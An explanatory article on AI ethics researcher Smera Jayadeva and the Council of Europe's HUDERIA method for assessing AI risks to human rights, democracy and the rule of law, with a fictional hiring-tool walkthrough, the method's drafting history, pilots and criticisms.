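# Smera Jayadeva and human rights impact assessment for AI

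## Smera Jayadeva's career, stated views and part in HUDERIA

Smera Jayadeva researches the ethics of artificial intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. Her work there includes support for HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's guidance for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments and companies may use all, part or none of HUDERIA, as it is not law. A committee of states adopted the method in November 2024, by which time the Turing had worked on it with the Council for about four years. Most of what Jayadeva has published is also joint work. Her own views are easiest to see in her master's thesis, an interview about young people and AI, and some brief remarks at an international forum.

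### Posts and joint research

The Alan Turing Institute lists Smera Jayadeva as a Researcher in Ethics and Responsible Research Innovation within its Public Policy Programme, which it set up in 2018 to help governments use data-intensive technology. She is also a Visiting Researcher at the Digital Environment Research Institute of Queen Mary University of London, where David Leslie, the Turing's director of ethics research, is a professor. The Turing lists her interests as the effects of data and technology on power, culture and policy. Its page is undated, and although she still introduced herself as a Turing researcher in December 2024, either post may have changed by late 2026.

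Earlier she was a research assistant at the Turing, working on data justice. The Institute ran its data justice project with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an initiative of governments. DEF (2022), an Indian organisation that worked on the project, wrote in a preface to its report that practitioners tended to treat data governance as complying with privacy rules or designing products ethically. It said the project aimed to get them to also ask who has access to data, and who is visible and represented in the data developers use to build AI.

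Jayadeva co-wrote three of the project's reports. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* by Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) is a literature review with twelve authors. *Data Justice Stories* by Leslie, Briggs and colleagues (2022) is a collection of case studies, on which she is listed fourth of ten. *Data Justice in Practice* by Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) is a guide for developers, which the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal commissioned in collaboration with a GPAI working group. She later co-wrote *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), an introductory workbook on AI ethics for civil servants. She and eleven others also wrote *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* by Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), about the large general-purpose models that developers adapt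 to many tasks. Because each of these publications has ten or more authors, they are good evidence of what she has worked on but weak evidence of her opinion on any single point.

### The thesis on medical machine learning in India

Jayadeva defended her master's thesis, *Systems in the subcontinent*, at Charles University in Prague on 15 September 2021 and received the grade "excellent". Her degree was in security, intelligence and strategic studies, which may explain why the thesis treats a medical technology as a danger to whole groups of people. Jivanta Schottli supervised the thesis and Federica Prina examined it.

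The thesis is about the ethical questions raised by machine learning (software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions) in Indian healthcare. Jayadeva accepts that the technology could transform a health sector with poor infrastructure and long delays, but she worries that it may also automate existing divisions of class, caste, sex, religion and region. She starts with two problems, biases that can kill and the privacy of data, and then considers the wider ecosystem in which the technology operates. She focuses on the Indian "subaltern", people whom the social order shuts out of power.

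Her central argument is that a biased system reveals more about social hierarchy and discrimination than about the quality of the technology. Suppose a diagnostic model performs badly for women from poor districts because hospitals there seldom treated them and so kept few records of them. An engineer will find a gap in the data, but on Jayadeva's view that gap reflects who received care. If so, a technical repair may improve the model's score without addressing the cause. The argument is limited because some biases come from engineering decisions, such as predicting a patient's medical costs when the hospital wanted to know their medical need, and developers can correct those without first reforming society.

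Jayadeva distinguishes the ethics of design from the ethics of use and looks to both to reduce risk. Design covers developers' decisions, such as which data to collect, what the model should predict and whom to test it on. Use covers the later decisions of hospitals and clinicians, such as which patients to apply the model to and how far to rely on its results. A carefully built model can still do harm in a clinic whose patients differ from those in the training data. She also argues that technology affects the balance of power between people as well as what individuals do, so a good outcome for one patient would not settle the ethical question.

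### The interview on young people

In *AI and U*, an interview for young readers, Jayadeva answered questions from a friend who did not challenge her answers. The interview is undated, but she mentions ChatGPT, so it took place after that tool's release in late 2022. She traces bias to the collection and curation of data. She gives the example of recruitment, where she says many models have put women at a disadvantage because the training data leaned towards men, often men of higher social class. She told her readers that AI is not free of bias because "it is trained by humans and humans have bias". This is a simpler version of the thesis. The social hierarchy she described in India enters AI systems through data collection.

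On children's safety, she reasoned that curiosity will lead children to explore regardless of what adults tell them, so guardians, schools and politicians are responsible for how they use AI. She did not include the companies that make the chatbots, but this may be a matter of emphasis, because elsewhere in the interview she called for students, parents and teachers to look into design choices and how developers collect and use data. She wanted young people to know that their data is valuable and that others could use it against them later, and she encouraged them to organise with school friends and approach politicians. She thought the law protected them better in the UK and Europe than in the United States or India.

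She took no side on whether schools should allow or ban generative AI. If pupils use it, she said, it should help them without replacing the effort of learning, and a school that adopts it needs a lasting plan for evaluating its design, development and use. She also said that chatbots "don't actually know anything" and that pupils should not trust them. Her warning was about the systems of that time and applies less well to today's far more capable models.

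### What a human rights impact assessment is

A human rights impact assessment is a structured check, before and during a project, of whose rights the project may harm, how badly, and what the people in charge will do about it. Jayadeva shows how it differs from other checks with the example of a company that wants software to rank job applicants. A technical safety test would measure how often the model makes mistakes and check whether unusual inputs cause it to fail or an outsider could tamper with it. A data protection assessment would examine whether the company has a lawful basis for using people's CVs, collects only the data it needs and keeps the files secure. The software could pass both and still turn women away because it accurately reproduces the choices of managers who preferred men.

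A human rights impact assessment starts with the applicants. The assessors identify which groups the software could affect and which rights are at stake, here the right not to suffer discrimination. They then judge how serious the harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether it could be reversed, and they decide how a rejected applicant can get the decision corrected. The three checks overlap. European data protection law also refers to people's rights and freedoms, and a careful data protection assessment would reveal the problem affecting women applicants. But that law applies only where someone processes personal data, and a model used to choose which districts receive more police patrols may use none.

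HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. These are harder to assess because no single person holds them as rights. The Council's early outline dealt with this through "rights proxies", individual rights that can stand in for the wider institution, as the right to vote might for democracy. The legal procedure also had to fit the way engineers work. Leslie and his co-authors, who drafted the first full proposal, told the Council that they knew of no clear precedent for combining human rights due diligence (the steps by which an organisation finds, prevents and remedies harm to rights) with the technical governance of AI.

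At a forum session in December 2024, Matt O'Shaughnessy, then an adviser at the US State Department, compared HUDERIA with the general AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute (Digital Watch, *Risk & impact assessment of AI on human rights & democracy*, 2024). He said many of the main steps are similar, but HUDERIA gives more detail on matters such as involving affected people and providing remedies. He expected HUDERIA to be most useful to organisations that already manage AI risk and need more help with rights.

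### The Council of Europe and the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It has 46 member states, according to *Securing the Digital Future*, a page on its website about digital rights. It is the custodian of the European Convention on Human Rights, a convention on personal data and the European Social Charter, as Lord Tim Clement-Jones noted in his foreword to *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021).

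In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature. The part relevant to HUDERIA is Chapter V, which consists of Article 16. It requires each state that joins to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the harm, take account of affected people's views where appropriate, and continue through the life of the system. States must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties fall on governments, which decide what to require of public bodies and companies. The treaty does not prescribe a method of assessment.

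Albania signed the treaty on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21, including non-European countries such as Canada and Japan (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe announced. According to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council, and enters into force at the start of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification, so the treaty could not have taken effect before October 2026. Whether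 it was in force by December depends on ratifications after June.

### How HUDERIA came about

The work that led to HUDERIA began before the treaty had a text. In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the member states, asked an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Leslie dates the Turing team's involvement to 2020. That December the ad hoc committee concluded that existing law was inadequate and that a new framework was needed. The Turing then explained the committee's study to general readers in the 2021 primer for which Clement-Jones wrote the foreword. Jayadeva is not one of the primer's six authors.

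The ad hoc committee's policy development group next outlined an impact assessment and gave the Turing a mandate to make it usable. The group wanted a single method combining human rights assessment with existing ways of assessing algorithms. It asked for precautionary measures where a high risk could not be mitigated, effort in proportion to the risk, and a way to grade the likelihood and extent of harm.

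The Alan Turing Institute submitted its proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, in September 2021. David Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell, Morgan Briggs and Cami Rincon wrote the proposal, which runs to more than 300 pages. Jayadeva was not an author; she defended her thesis in Prague that same month.

In the 2021 proposal, "HUDERIA" meant only the impact assessment, one of four parts, and the whole had a longer title, abbreviated as HUDERAF. The fourth part was an "assurance case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a project team had met its goals. In the method that the Council eventually adopted, HUDERIA is the name of the whole and the fourth part is a mitigation plan. Leslie and colleagues also designed their proposal to help people comply with a binding legal framework on AI. The Council later produced a binding treaty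 but kept the assessment method outside it.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over and negotiated the treaty. The Committee of Ministers instructed it to produce a non-binding method to support the treaty's implementation. According to slides by Vadim Pak, a legal adviser to the CAI, the Turing advised the Council's secretariat and experts on the drafting in 2022 and 2023, and the CAI examined a first draft on 11 to 13 January 2023. Pak's *Introducing the HUDERIA* describes the three levels on which the committee then told the secretariat to proceed. The binding treaty would contain a general duty to manage risks and impacts, a separate, non-binding methodology would offer guidance on how to do so, and a more concrete model, also non-binding, would help people apply the methodology.

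Several states tested a draft of the HUDERIA Methodology in the summer of 2024, and the CAI adopted the Methodology on 28 November. The Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. The CAI adopted the first part of the HUDERIA Model on 5 November 2025, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 25 February 2026. This part consists of materials for COBRA, the context-based risk analysis with which an assessment normally begins. The Council of Europe published the two texts together that April as *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The Model was still incomplete, and the Council planned a section on roles and responsibilities for later in 2026.

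The Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as stand-alone guidance that has no legal effect and should not be used to interpret the treaty. A state can therefore meet its duties under Chapter V with another method or with only parts of HUDERIA. The Council says its own committee created HUDERIA, and it credits the original proposal to the Turing as an institute.

### Jayadeva's part

The main evidence linking Jayadeva by name to HUDERIA's history is her own statement. On 16 December 2024, less than three weeks after the CAI adopted the Methodology, she opened a session on AI risk at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh. She told the audience she was proud to have "supported in helping publish and develop this human rights impact assessment framework", which she described as work the Turing had done with the Council of Europe. The automatic transcript published by Digital Watch spells her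 name "Samara Jaideva", so a search for the correct spelling can miss the statement.

Jayadeva said only that she "supported" the work on HUDERIA. She did not claim to have written it or led the work, and she did not say which parts she worked on or when. The 2021 proposal was complete before any of her dated work at the Turing, so she most probably contributed to the later drafting, when the Institute was advising the secretariat. Pak lists GPAI's *Data Justice in Practice* guidance among several dozen sources for the proposed methodology, and Jayadeva co-wrote the developers' guide of that name. The drafters therefore drew on a body of guidance that she had helped to write, though its inclusion in such a long list doesn't show how much it influenced them.

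Leslie described HUDERIA's four elements at the session and called its adoption a historic moment. Jayadeva spoke again only at the end, in remarks that the transcript runs together with his. She picked out other speakers' points about involving stakeholders and civil society, spotting risks early and training people with the right skills. She said these create a strong "ecosystem" in which tools like HUDERIA can help people identify and reduce risks. She finished with "move fast and save things", a phrase she credited to Leslie.

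## How HUDERIA assesses an AI system

An assessment under HUDERIA has four elements. COBRA, the context-based risk analysis, gathers information about the system and helps the organisation decide how much further work is needed. The stakeholder engagement process brings in people the system may affect. The risk and impact assessment examines possible harms in detail, and the mitigation plan sets out what the organisation will do about them. The Council of Europe lets organisations change the order of the elements and advises them to keep reviewing the assessment while the system is in use.

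Suppose a retail chain receives 8,000 job applications a year, half of them from women. It wants a tool to rank the applicants so that its recruiters need to read only the top fifth. A supplier would train the tool on ten years of the chain's own hiring decisions. The chain hires people from the age of 16. The chain, its figures and its team's findings are all fictional.

### COBRA: scoping and risk factors

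COBRA has four steps. *HUDERIA*, a summary on the Council of Europe's website, lists only three because it omits preliminary scoping. During preliminary scoping, a team with technical and non-technical members reads the business case and other project documents. The team records what the system is for, where it will operate, what data it will use and how far people will intervene in its decisions. It also lists the people the system may affect and makes a first map of who is responsible for what.

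Even at this stage, scoping can reveal what a tool will do in practice. The chain's managers describe theirs as an aid to recruiters, but recruiters will open only the top fifth of applications, so the tool will in effect reject 6,400 people a year without anyone reading what they submitted.

The team then looks for risk factors, which are characteristics of a system or its context that affect the probability of harm. The Council sorts them into three groups. The application context includes the sector, the law, the number of people affected and any history of discrimination. The design and development context covers the data, the model and how the developers test it. The deployment context covers the system in use, including whether its operators have enough training to notice when it goes wrong.

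The Council describes a risk factor as a condition correlated with a higher chance of harm, which the team should therefore anticipate. The factor need not cause the harm. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) used almost the same words and traced the concept to medicine and public health. The chain's record of preferring men is a factor of this kind. It does not prove that the new tool will treat women unfairly, since the developers may correct for it, but the team does not need proof before it investigates. Removing a factor will not always remove the harm. If the developers delete each applicant's sex from the data, the tool may still favour men through details correlated with sex, such as an unbroken record of full-time work. Some of the Council's factors are closer to causes, such as inaccurate training data, which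 can lead directly to wrong results.

The HUDERIA Model helps teams find these factors with three lists, Resources A, B and C, one for each context. Together they have 34 entries, each with one or more questions and an explanation of why they matter. Some also give an example. Entries A.4.1, B.6.1 and C.5.1 all apply to the chain. A.4.1 is about existing patterns of discrimination, and its example is close to the chain's tool: a system for screening job applications in science and technology that learned from past hiring data and repeated the discrimination in it. B.6.1 covers hidden proxies for protected characteristics, such as the unbroken work record. C.5.1 is about the risk of an "illusory" sense of human oversight, where a person is nominally in charge but the system does most of the work.

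For entry A.4.3, the team considers whether children are likely to use the system or be affected by it. The Council gives children a separate entry because their capacities are still developing, they depend on others, and they have limited ability to give informed consent or seek redress. A general check for vulnerable groups may miss the resulting risks. The chain receives applications from 16- and 17-year-olds, and a model trained mostly on adults' careers may rank them low simply because they have had little time to work.

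### COBRA: mapping and triage

In the mapping step, the team moves from risk factors to harms. Resource E describes 17 areas of concern, such as privacy, education and the rule of law, with examples of AI-related risks and references to relevant treaties. The entry on labour covers biased, opaque or unfair decisions about hiring, firing and promotion. The entry on children covers fake images that mislead them, advertising that exploits their vulnerabilities and the use of generative AI to groom or extort them. It cites the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, among other instruments. Resource F matches each sector it lists with areas from Resource E. The committee that adopted the Model considered a Resource D but did not include it.

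Resource F is a useful prompt but an incomplete list. It describes employment in public administration and in the private sector in the same terms, yet only the public entry refers to health and to physical and mental integrity. Neither entry refers to children, although the labour entry in Resource E mentions child labour. If the chain's team relied on the private-sector entry alone, it would overlook the chain's teenage applicants.

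For each possible harm, the team makes a first estimate of four variables. Scale is "the seriousness of the potential harm". Scope includes the number of people affected, their protected characteristics or vulnerability, and the time frame of the impacts. Reversibility is how far the team could repair the harm or return people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Probability is how likely the harm is to occur. The Council uses "severity" to mean scale, scope and reversibility together.

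The team should do more of the later work, and do it more thoroughly, the more severe and probable the harm is. The Council gives no formula or threshold for this, and a team may use scores, a risk matrix or written rules. For human rights, the Council suggests that the method account for both grave harm to a few people and slighter harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it draws attention to widespread and long-lasting effects.

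The last step of COBRA is triage. If the team concludes that the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or that any impacts would be insignificant, it can end the assessment there. It can also end the assessment by deciding not to build a system that is incompatible with those standards. If the possible impacts are serious, the assessment continues. Triage can spare the developer of a tool for sorting warehouse stock, for example, a long consultation. But mistakes matter most in COBRA, because a harm that the team misses at this stage may never get a full assessment.

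Triage also includes six "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all. The team considers:

- whether AI suits the problem, or whether existing methods would do better
- whether the system will meet the organisation's needs
- whether its effects will be fair across the groups affected
- whether the data are good enough
- whether there are enough staff and resources to manage the risks
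- how people might misuse the system.

The chain might find that two extra recruiters and a standard application form would solve its problem with less risk. In this illustration, the team decides that the tool could still be worth having. But it rates discrimination against women as a serious and probable harm, so it goes on to the other elements.

### Involving the people affected

Stakeholder engagement is optional in HUDERIA. The organisation uses COBRA's results to decide whether to do it and in what form. Engagement begins with an analysis of the groups that the system may affect. The team looks especially for people who are disproportionately at risk, particularly vulnerable to harm or least able to influence how the system works.

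Team members then consider how their own background, education and place in the organisation may prevent them from noticing certain harms, and whose views are missing. After that they set objectives, choose a method and carry it out. The method should suit the people concerned, so it should be age-appropriate for the chain's younger applicants. It also has to fit the time and money available. The Council of Europe has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for more detailed guidance on engagement.

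The chain's team consists of three engineers and a personnel manager, none of whom has returned to work after years of caring for a child. They interview rejected applicants, a parents' group and a youth employment charity. Several parents point out that the application form has fields for dates of employment but no space to explain a gap. The team had not thought of this, and testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed it, because the explanations were never in the data. The team records what it has learned and adds the problem to its list of harms.

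### The full assessment

In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines the findings of COBRA and any stakeholder engagement more closely. The Council of Europe expects that organisations may need it only for certain systems, particularly those that pose significant risks. The team first works out how each harm could happen and looks for harms it has missed. It then assesses the four variables again, this time in detail and with attention to differences between groups.

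In the chain's case, managers preferred men, so men with unbroken careers dominate the records of successful applicants. The tool learns to favour such careers, so it ranks women who have taken time out below the top fifth, and no recruiter sees their applications. Knowing this sequence helps the team because they can intervene at any point.

On scale, the team finds that losing a chance of work would hurt most applicants, but would be more serious for the long-term unemployed. On scope, it estimates the number of people affected and their level of exposure, which is the proportion of a group that suffers the harm. Parents returning to work may be a small share of the applicants, but if the tool marks down nearly all of them, their exposure is high. The team also considers cumulative effects. If several retailers buy the same tool, they may all reject the same person for the same reason.

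Reversibility depends on timing. A recruiter can reconsider an application while the job is open, but the loss is much harder to undo once someone else has started work. To judge probability, the team runs the tool on a year of past applications. The tool places 1,000 of the 4,000 men in the top fifth but only 600 of the 4,000 women. This gap does not prove discrimination, because the two groups might differ in relevant experience. But most of it remains when the team compares men and women with similar experience, so the team concludes that the harm is likely. The team can then use the assessed list of harms to plan.

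### Mitigation, remedy and review

The mitigation plan starts from this list and from the organisation's legal obligations. If the team cannot deal with every harm at once, it prioritises them by relative probability and severity. For each harm, it considers four responses in order of preference: avoiding the harm by changing the system or project at the outset, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation, or compensating them. Compensation is for cases where the other responses are neither possible nor effective.

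The chain could avoid much of the harm by having the supplier build a tool that compares applications with the skills each job requires, instead of training it on its managers' past choices. To mitigate the remaining harm, it adds space on the form to explain gaps, and recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications every month. If they find that the tool has wrongly marked someone down, a recruiter who has not seen the score reconsiders the application. If the original job has gone, the chain offers the applicant the next suitable vacancy, or pays compensation if there is none.

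People can use a remedy only if they know the system has affected them, so the Council recommends giving them clear and meaningful information about the system and its effects. The chain tells applicants that a tool ranks them, gives the main reasons for a low rank in plain language and explains how to ask for a person to review it. Its finished plan lists the measures, the people responsible for each, the remedies available and the arrangements for monitoring. The team can also return to the zero questions at this point and decide that the tool isn't worth using.

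The organisation keeps reviewing the system until it retires it. Changes to the model, the data, the law or people's behaviour may make an earlier assessment wrong. If the chain's managers start using the same scores a year later to choose whom to promote, the team has to assess the tool again even though it is unchanged, because it now affects existing staff and different decisions. The Council lets organisations decide how often to review a system and what should trigger an extra review, but it advises more frequent checks where circumstances change quickly.

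### How the 2021 proposal scored risk

The original proposal for the Council gave each possible harm a number. Leslie and colleagues called it the risk index number and calculated it by addition:

Risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

| Component | Scores |
|---|---|
| Gravity of the harm at its worst | 1 minor or moderate; 2 serious; 3 critical; 4 catastrophic |
| Number of people affected | 0.5 for up to 10,000; 1 for up to 100,000; 1.5 for up to 1 million; 2 for more |
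| Likelihood | 1 unlikely; 2 possible; 3 likely; 4 very likely |

A total of 5 or less was low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. Suppose the chain plans to use its tool for five years, on about 40,000 applicants, which scores 1 for the number of people. The team considers discrimination against women both critical and likely, scoring 3 for each. The total is 7, a high risk, for which Leslie and colleagues recommended full risk management and comprehensive stakeholder engagement. If the team had called the harm serious instead of critical, the total would have been 6, a moderate risk, and a more targeted approach might have been acceptable after consultation. Harm is critical rather than serious if the damage to people's dignity or autonomy is enduring rather than temporary, and reasonable people could disagree about which applies to a lost job.

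Leslie and colleagues added the scores because the categories are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the underlying quantity. Each step in the number of people, for example, is a tenfold increase. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, and risk analysts commonly multiply severity by likelihood. But each tenfold increase in people adds only half a point, so the number of people must increase a hundredfold to match one step in gravity or likelihood.

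The formula can rank a minor harm above a catastrophic one. A catastrophic harm, such as loss of life, that threatens no more than 10,000 people and is unlikely scores 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, a moderate risk. A minor harm that affects more than a million people and is very likely scores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, a high risk. Leslie and colleagues described the scores as provisional and used them only to decide how much risk management and engagement a project needed. When an unlikely harm still scored as a moderate or high risk, they wanted experts and stakeholders to confirm that it was unlikely.

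### What changed in the adopted version

The Council of Europe kept much of the proposal, including the idea of risk factors as correlates, the team's reflection on its own position and the order of preference for dealing with harm. It dropped the formula and left the choice of method to the authorities or the project team. The chain could therefore still use the 2021 scores, while a competitor with a similar tool could use a different method and decide that it needed much less assessment. The Council also brought reversibility into the first estimate of risk, whereas Leslie and colleagues had left it for the full assessment.

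The 2021 questionnaire was more directive. A team that could not establish a legal basis for its system, or was unsure of it, was instructed to stop. A question specific to recruitment tools was whether the project would have openly reported processes to protect just and safe working conditions and the right to organise. A team with no plans for this had a "major" risk factor, and an automatic report listed what to examine next. The lists in the adopted version have no such triggers, and the team judges whether a system is incompatible with human rights.

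The Council also weakened the expectation that organisations would consult people. Leslie and colleagues wanted at least some consultation with affected people and relevant organisations even where the first analysis found no potential harm. Under the adopted version, the chain could have skipped this consultation and might then never have learned about the gaps on its application form.

The adopted version also changed the role of probability. In the 2021 proposal, probability helped determine how much work a project needed, but once the full assessment began, teams were to set priorities by severity and either leave probability out or treat it as secondary. This followed UN guidance on business and human rights. In the adopted version, teams use both severity and probability to decide what to address first. Suppose the chain also holds medical details about disabled applicants, and a leak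 is unlikely but would do lasting damage. The leak could be among the first problems the team tackled under the proposal, but its low probability could move it down the list under the adopted version.

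## What happened when HUDERIA was tried, and what critics say

Teams from seven states worked through a draft of HUDERIA in 2024, before the Council of Europe adopted it. Ukrainian companies then applied the method to their own products. Both trials produced useful complaints about the text but little evidence about whether the method prevents harm.

### The pilot in seven states

Pak recounts that the Council's secretariat proposed a joint pilot to the members of its AI committee in June 2023. Andorra, Canada, Israel, Japan, Moldova, the Netherlands and Ukraine volunteered. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the committee's September session, five brought their own use cases, either existing or under development. The Turing team made up a case for the other two.

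The teams included people from several disciplines. In June and July 2024 they attended a one-hour introduction, four three-hour online workshops and a final feedback session. The organisers wanted to know whether the draft was useful in practice and compatible with existing industry standards. The drafters then revised the text in response to the feedback.

Twelve hours of workshops can show whether a team can follow the instructions and where it gets stuck. Finding out whether the method protects people would require tracking the systems once they are in use or comparing the teams with others using a different method. The Council's report mentions no such comparison and does not list the harms the teams found or any changes they made to their systems.

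The committee supported the revised draft but wanted it to be easier to use. It asked for a core text of no more than 20 to 25 pages, more consistent technical terms and a clearer account of how to combine the risk variables. It also wanted teams to consider the "zero question" of whether to go ahead at all. The adopted Methodology is about 25 pages long and includes a set of zero questions, but users still have to choose how to combine the variables.

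The same official report lists Jayadeva as one of the five Turing researchers who, with the secretariat, presented the draft and the pilot results to the committee. It does not specify what she presented or whether she helped run the workshops.

### Ukraine's pilot with companies

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation opened a second pilot with a national webinar in September 2024. Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*, describe how it worked. Each company had a mentor with a legal focus, who helped it to complete the steps of HUDERIA and document them. The products were:

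- a video analytics platform
- assistive technologies for people managing autism or recovering from trauma
- a career-planning tool
- a fitness app that uses computer vision
- a tool that fills in doctors' reports
- a platform for analysing open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from public sources.

Participants asked for basic training in human rights, and the organisers gave them an introductory presentation during the pilot. They also wanted more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups, and a tool or guidance for checking compliance with the European Union's AI Act at the same time.

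These requests show that even with a mentor, the companies needed an introduction to the rights they were supposed to assess. A small firm working through HUDERIA alone would probably do a weaker assessment. Jordi Ascensi-Sala, who represents Andorra on the Council's committee, said at a European forum in May 2025 that small companies and municipalities would need training tools and a shared library of knowledge, according to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

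In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the "menu" of expertise in its AI sandbox, a scheme in which start-ups develop products with official support. The word "menu" suggests that using HUDERIA is optional. The ministry also plans to use the sandbox to test AI for public services.

Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot a "blueprint" for putting the treaty into practice, and say that with enough support a rights assessment leads to better products. Both have a stake in the pilot, since Leslie led the Turing's work on HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. They do not report how many companies finished or give an example of a product that a company changed or dropped because of its assessment. Their account is good evidence of what participants asked for, but the claim about better products needs support from someone outside the project who has read the assessments.

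### Training and later use

The Council of Europe launched the HUDERIA Academy on 16 June 2025, with participants from four continents. The Council's *HUDERIA Academy* page describes a two-day course in which participants apply the method to a model case. The Council and the Alan Turing Institute write the case from a partner organisation's proposal and keep it general enough that nobody can identify the country. Officials can therefore discuss failures more openly, but an invented case cannot show what happens when an assessment threatens a real product's budget or launch date.

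The Council launched the HUDERIA Platform, a forum for experts and practitioners, on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). The Platform's second meeting was in Strasbourg on 12 and 13 February 2026. Participants discussed the COBRA materials, documentation, grievance mechanisms, an online tool and a study of what private companies need, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026). They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Council's short public summary lists the topics but gives no conclusions.

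There are signs of wider interest. In January 2026 a new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over HUDERIA from the CAI. At its first meeting, in April, it admitted 34 organisations as observers. Several said they used HUDERIA, implemented it or drew inspiration from it, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). South Korea and Egypt, which had also requested observer status, spoke of aligning their national approaches with models such as HUDERIA. Applicants to a committee have reason to praise its work, so these statements are weak evidence of how many organisations have completed an assessment.

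Better evidence may come from an online platform that the Council of Europe plans to set up with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, by the end of June 2027 to collect examples of HUDERIA in use. However, the Council's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) give "successful use cases" as an example of what to collect. If the platform leaves out failures, readers will not be able to tell how often the method works.

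### What critics asked for in 2021

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), based in The Hague, criticised the plan for HUDERIA while the Council was still developing it. ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments* (2021) announced the two groups' paper on 23 November, two months after the Turing submitted its proposal. Rights impact assessments were popular at the time. In a public consultation by the Council, 81% of respondents chose them as a way of governing AI, and 70% chose audits.

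In *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law welcomed the idea of HUDERIA but warned that an assessment only produces a document, which does not oblige anyone to change a system. They used the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires an organisation to explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. A company that writes an assessment only for its own files does not meet this definition, because it has not explained its conduct to anyone else.

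| Demand in 2021 | What the Council adopted |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to carry out a HUDERIA | Not met. The treaty requires states to provide for risk assessment, but they may choose another method. |
| A public body that reviews assessments and can demand changes | Not met. States may set one up themselves. |
| Outside expertise for developers who assess themselves | Partly met. Teams should consider it, depending on the risks. |
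| Assessment from the first idea until after launch | Met, as voluntary guidance. |
| Social as well as technical evidence | Met, as voluntary guidance. |
| Public access to the results | Partly met. The Council suggests publishing findings but does not require it. |
| Decision-making power for affected groups, such as a vote or veto | Not met. The Council encourages participation but gives no vote or veto. |

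The Council accepted much of the advice about what a good assessment contains, but did not adopt the measures that would have given outsiders power over the result.

### Voluntary guidance and self-assessment

HUDERIA is not legally binding, and its defenders say the binding duty belongs in the treaty and in national law. The secretariat and the Turing told the committee in 2024 that national authorities are better placed to make regulatory choices because they know their own legal and social conditions. Diplomacy was another reason for flexibility. Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, said of the treaty that a global approach meant accommodating more diverse interests, according to the transcript in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). A compulsory method would probably have been even harder to agree on.

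This reply depends on governments acting. A government could require HUDERIA by law, or a city could refuse to buy an AI system until the supplier had completed an assessment. Without such a requirement, a company under pressure to launch can skip the assessment without penalty. At a UN side event in July 2026, the OECD made a similar point about human rights due diligence in general, saying that companies already have the frameworks they need and that the problem is consistent implementation and enforcement, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026).

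A legal duty would not remove the problem of self-assessment. The team that judges the risks may work for the managers who want to sell the product, and it can end the assessment at COBRA if it decides that the risks are insignificant. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also pointed out that any such triage is circular, because it requires knowing a system's risks to human rights before assessing them.

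There are good reasons for developers to do the first assessment. They know their system best and can change it while changes are still easy, whereas an outside auditor often arrives when the main decisions are already final. No regulator could examine every AI system in depth, so some triage is unavoidable. But these reasons do not justify leaving developers' assessments unchecked. A regulator could inspect a sample of the assessments that companies ended early, where a missed harm is least likely to come to light. The Ukrainian mentors gave companies expert help, but Leslie and Klymchuk do not describe them as having any power to reject an assessment.

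### Engagement and judgements of severity

A company can consult people so late or so selectively that nothing they say affects the product. The critics of 2021 wanted to prevent this by giving affected groups decision-making power and civil society organisations the money and training to take part. The Council instead made engagement optional, although in the summer of 2024 Pak had described diligent engagement as "essential" for including affected people's views.

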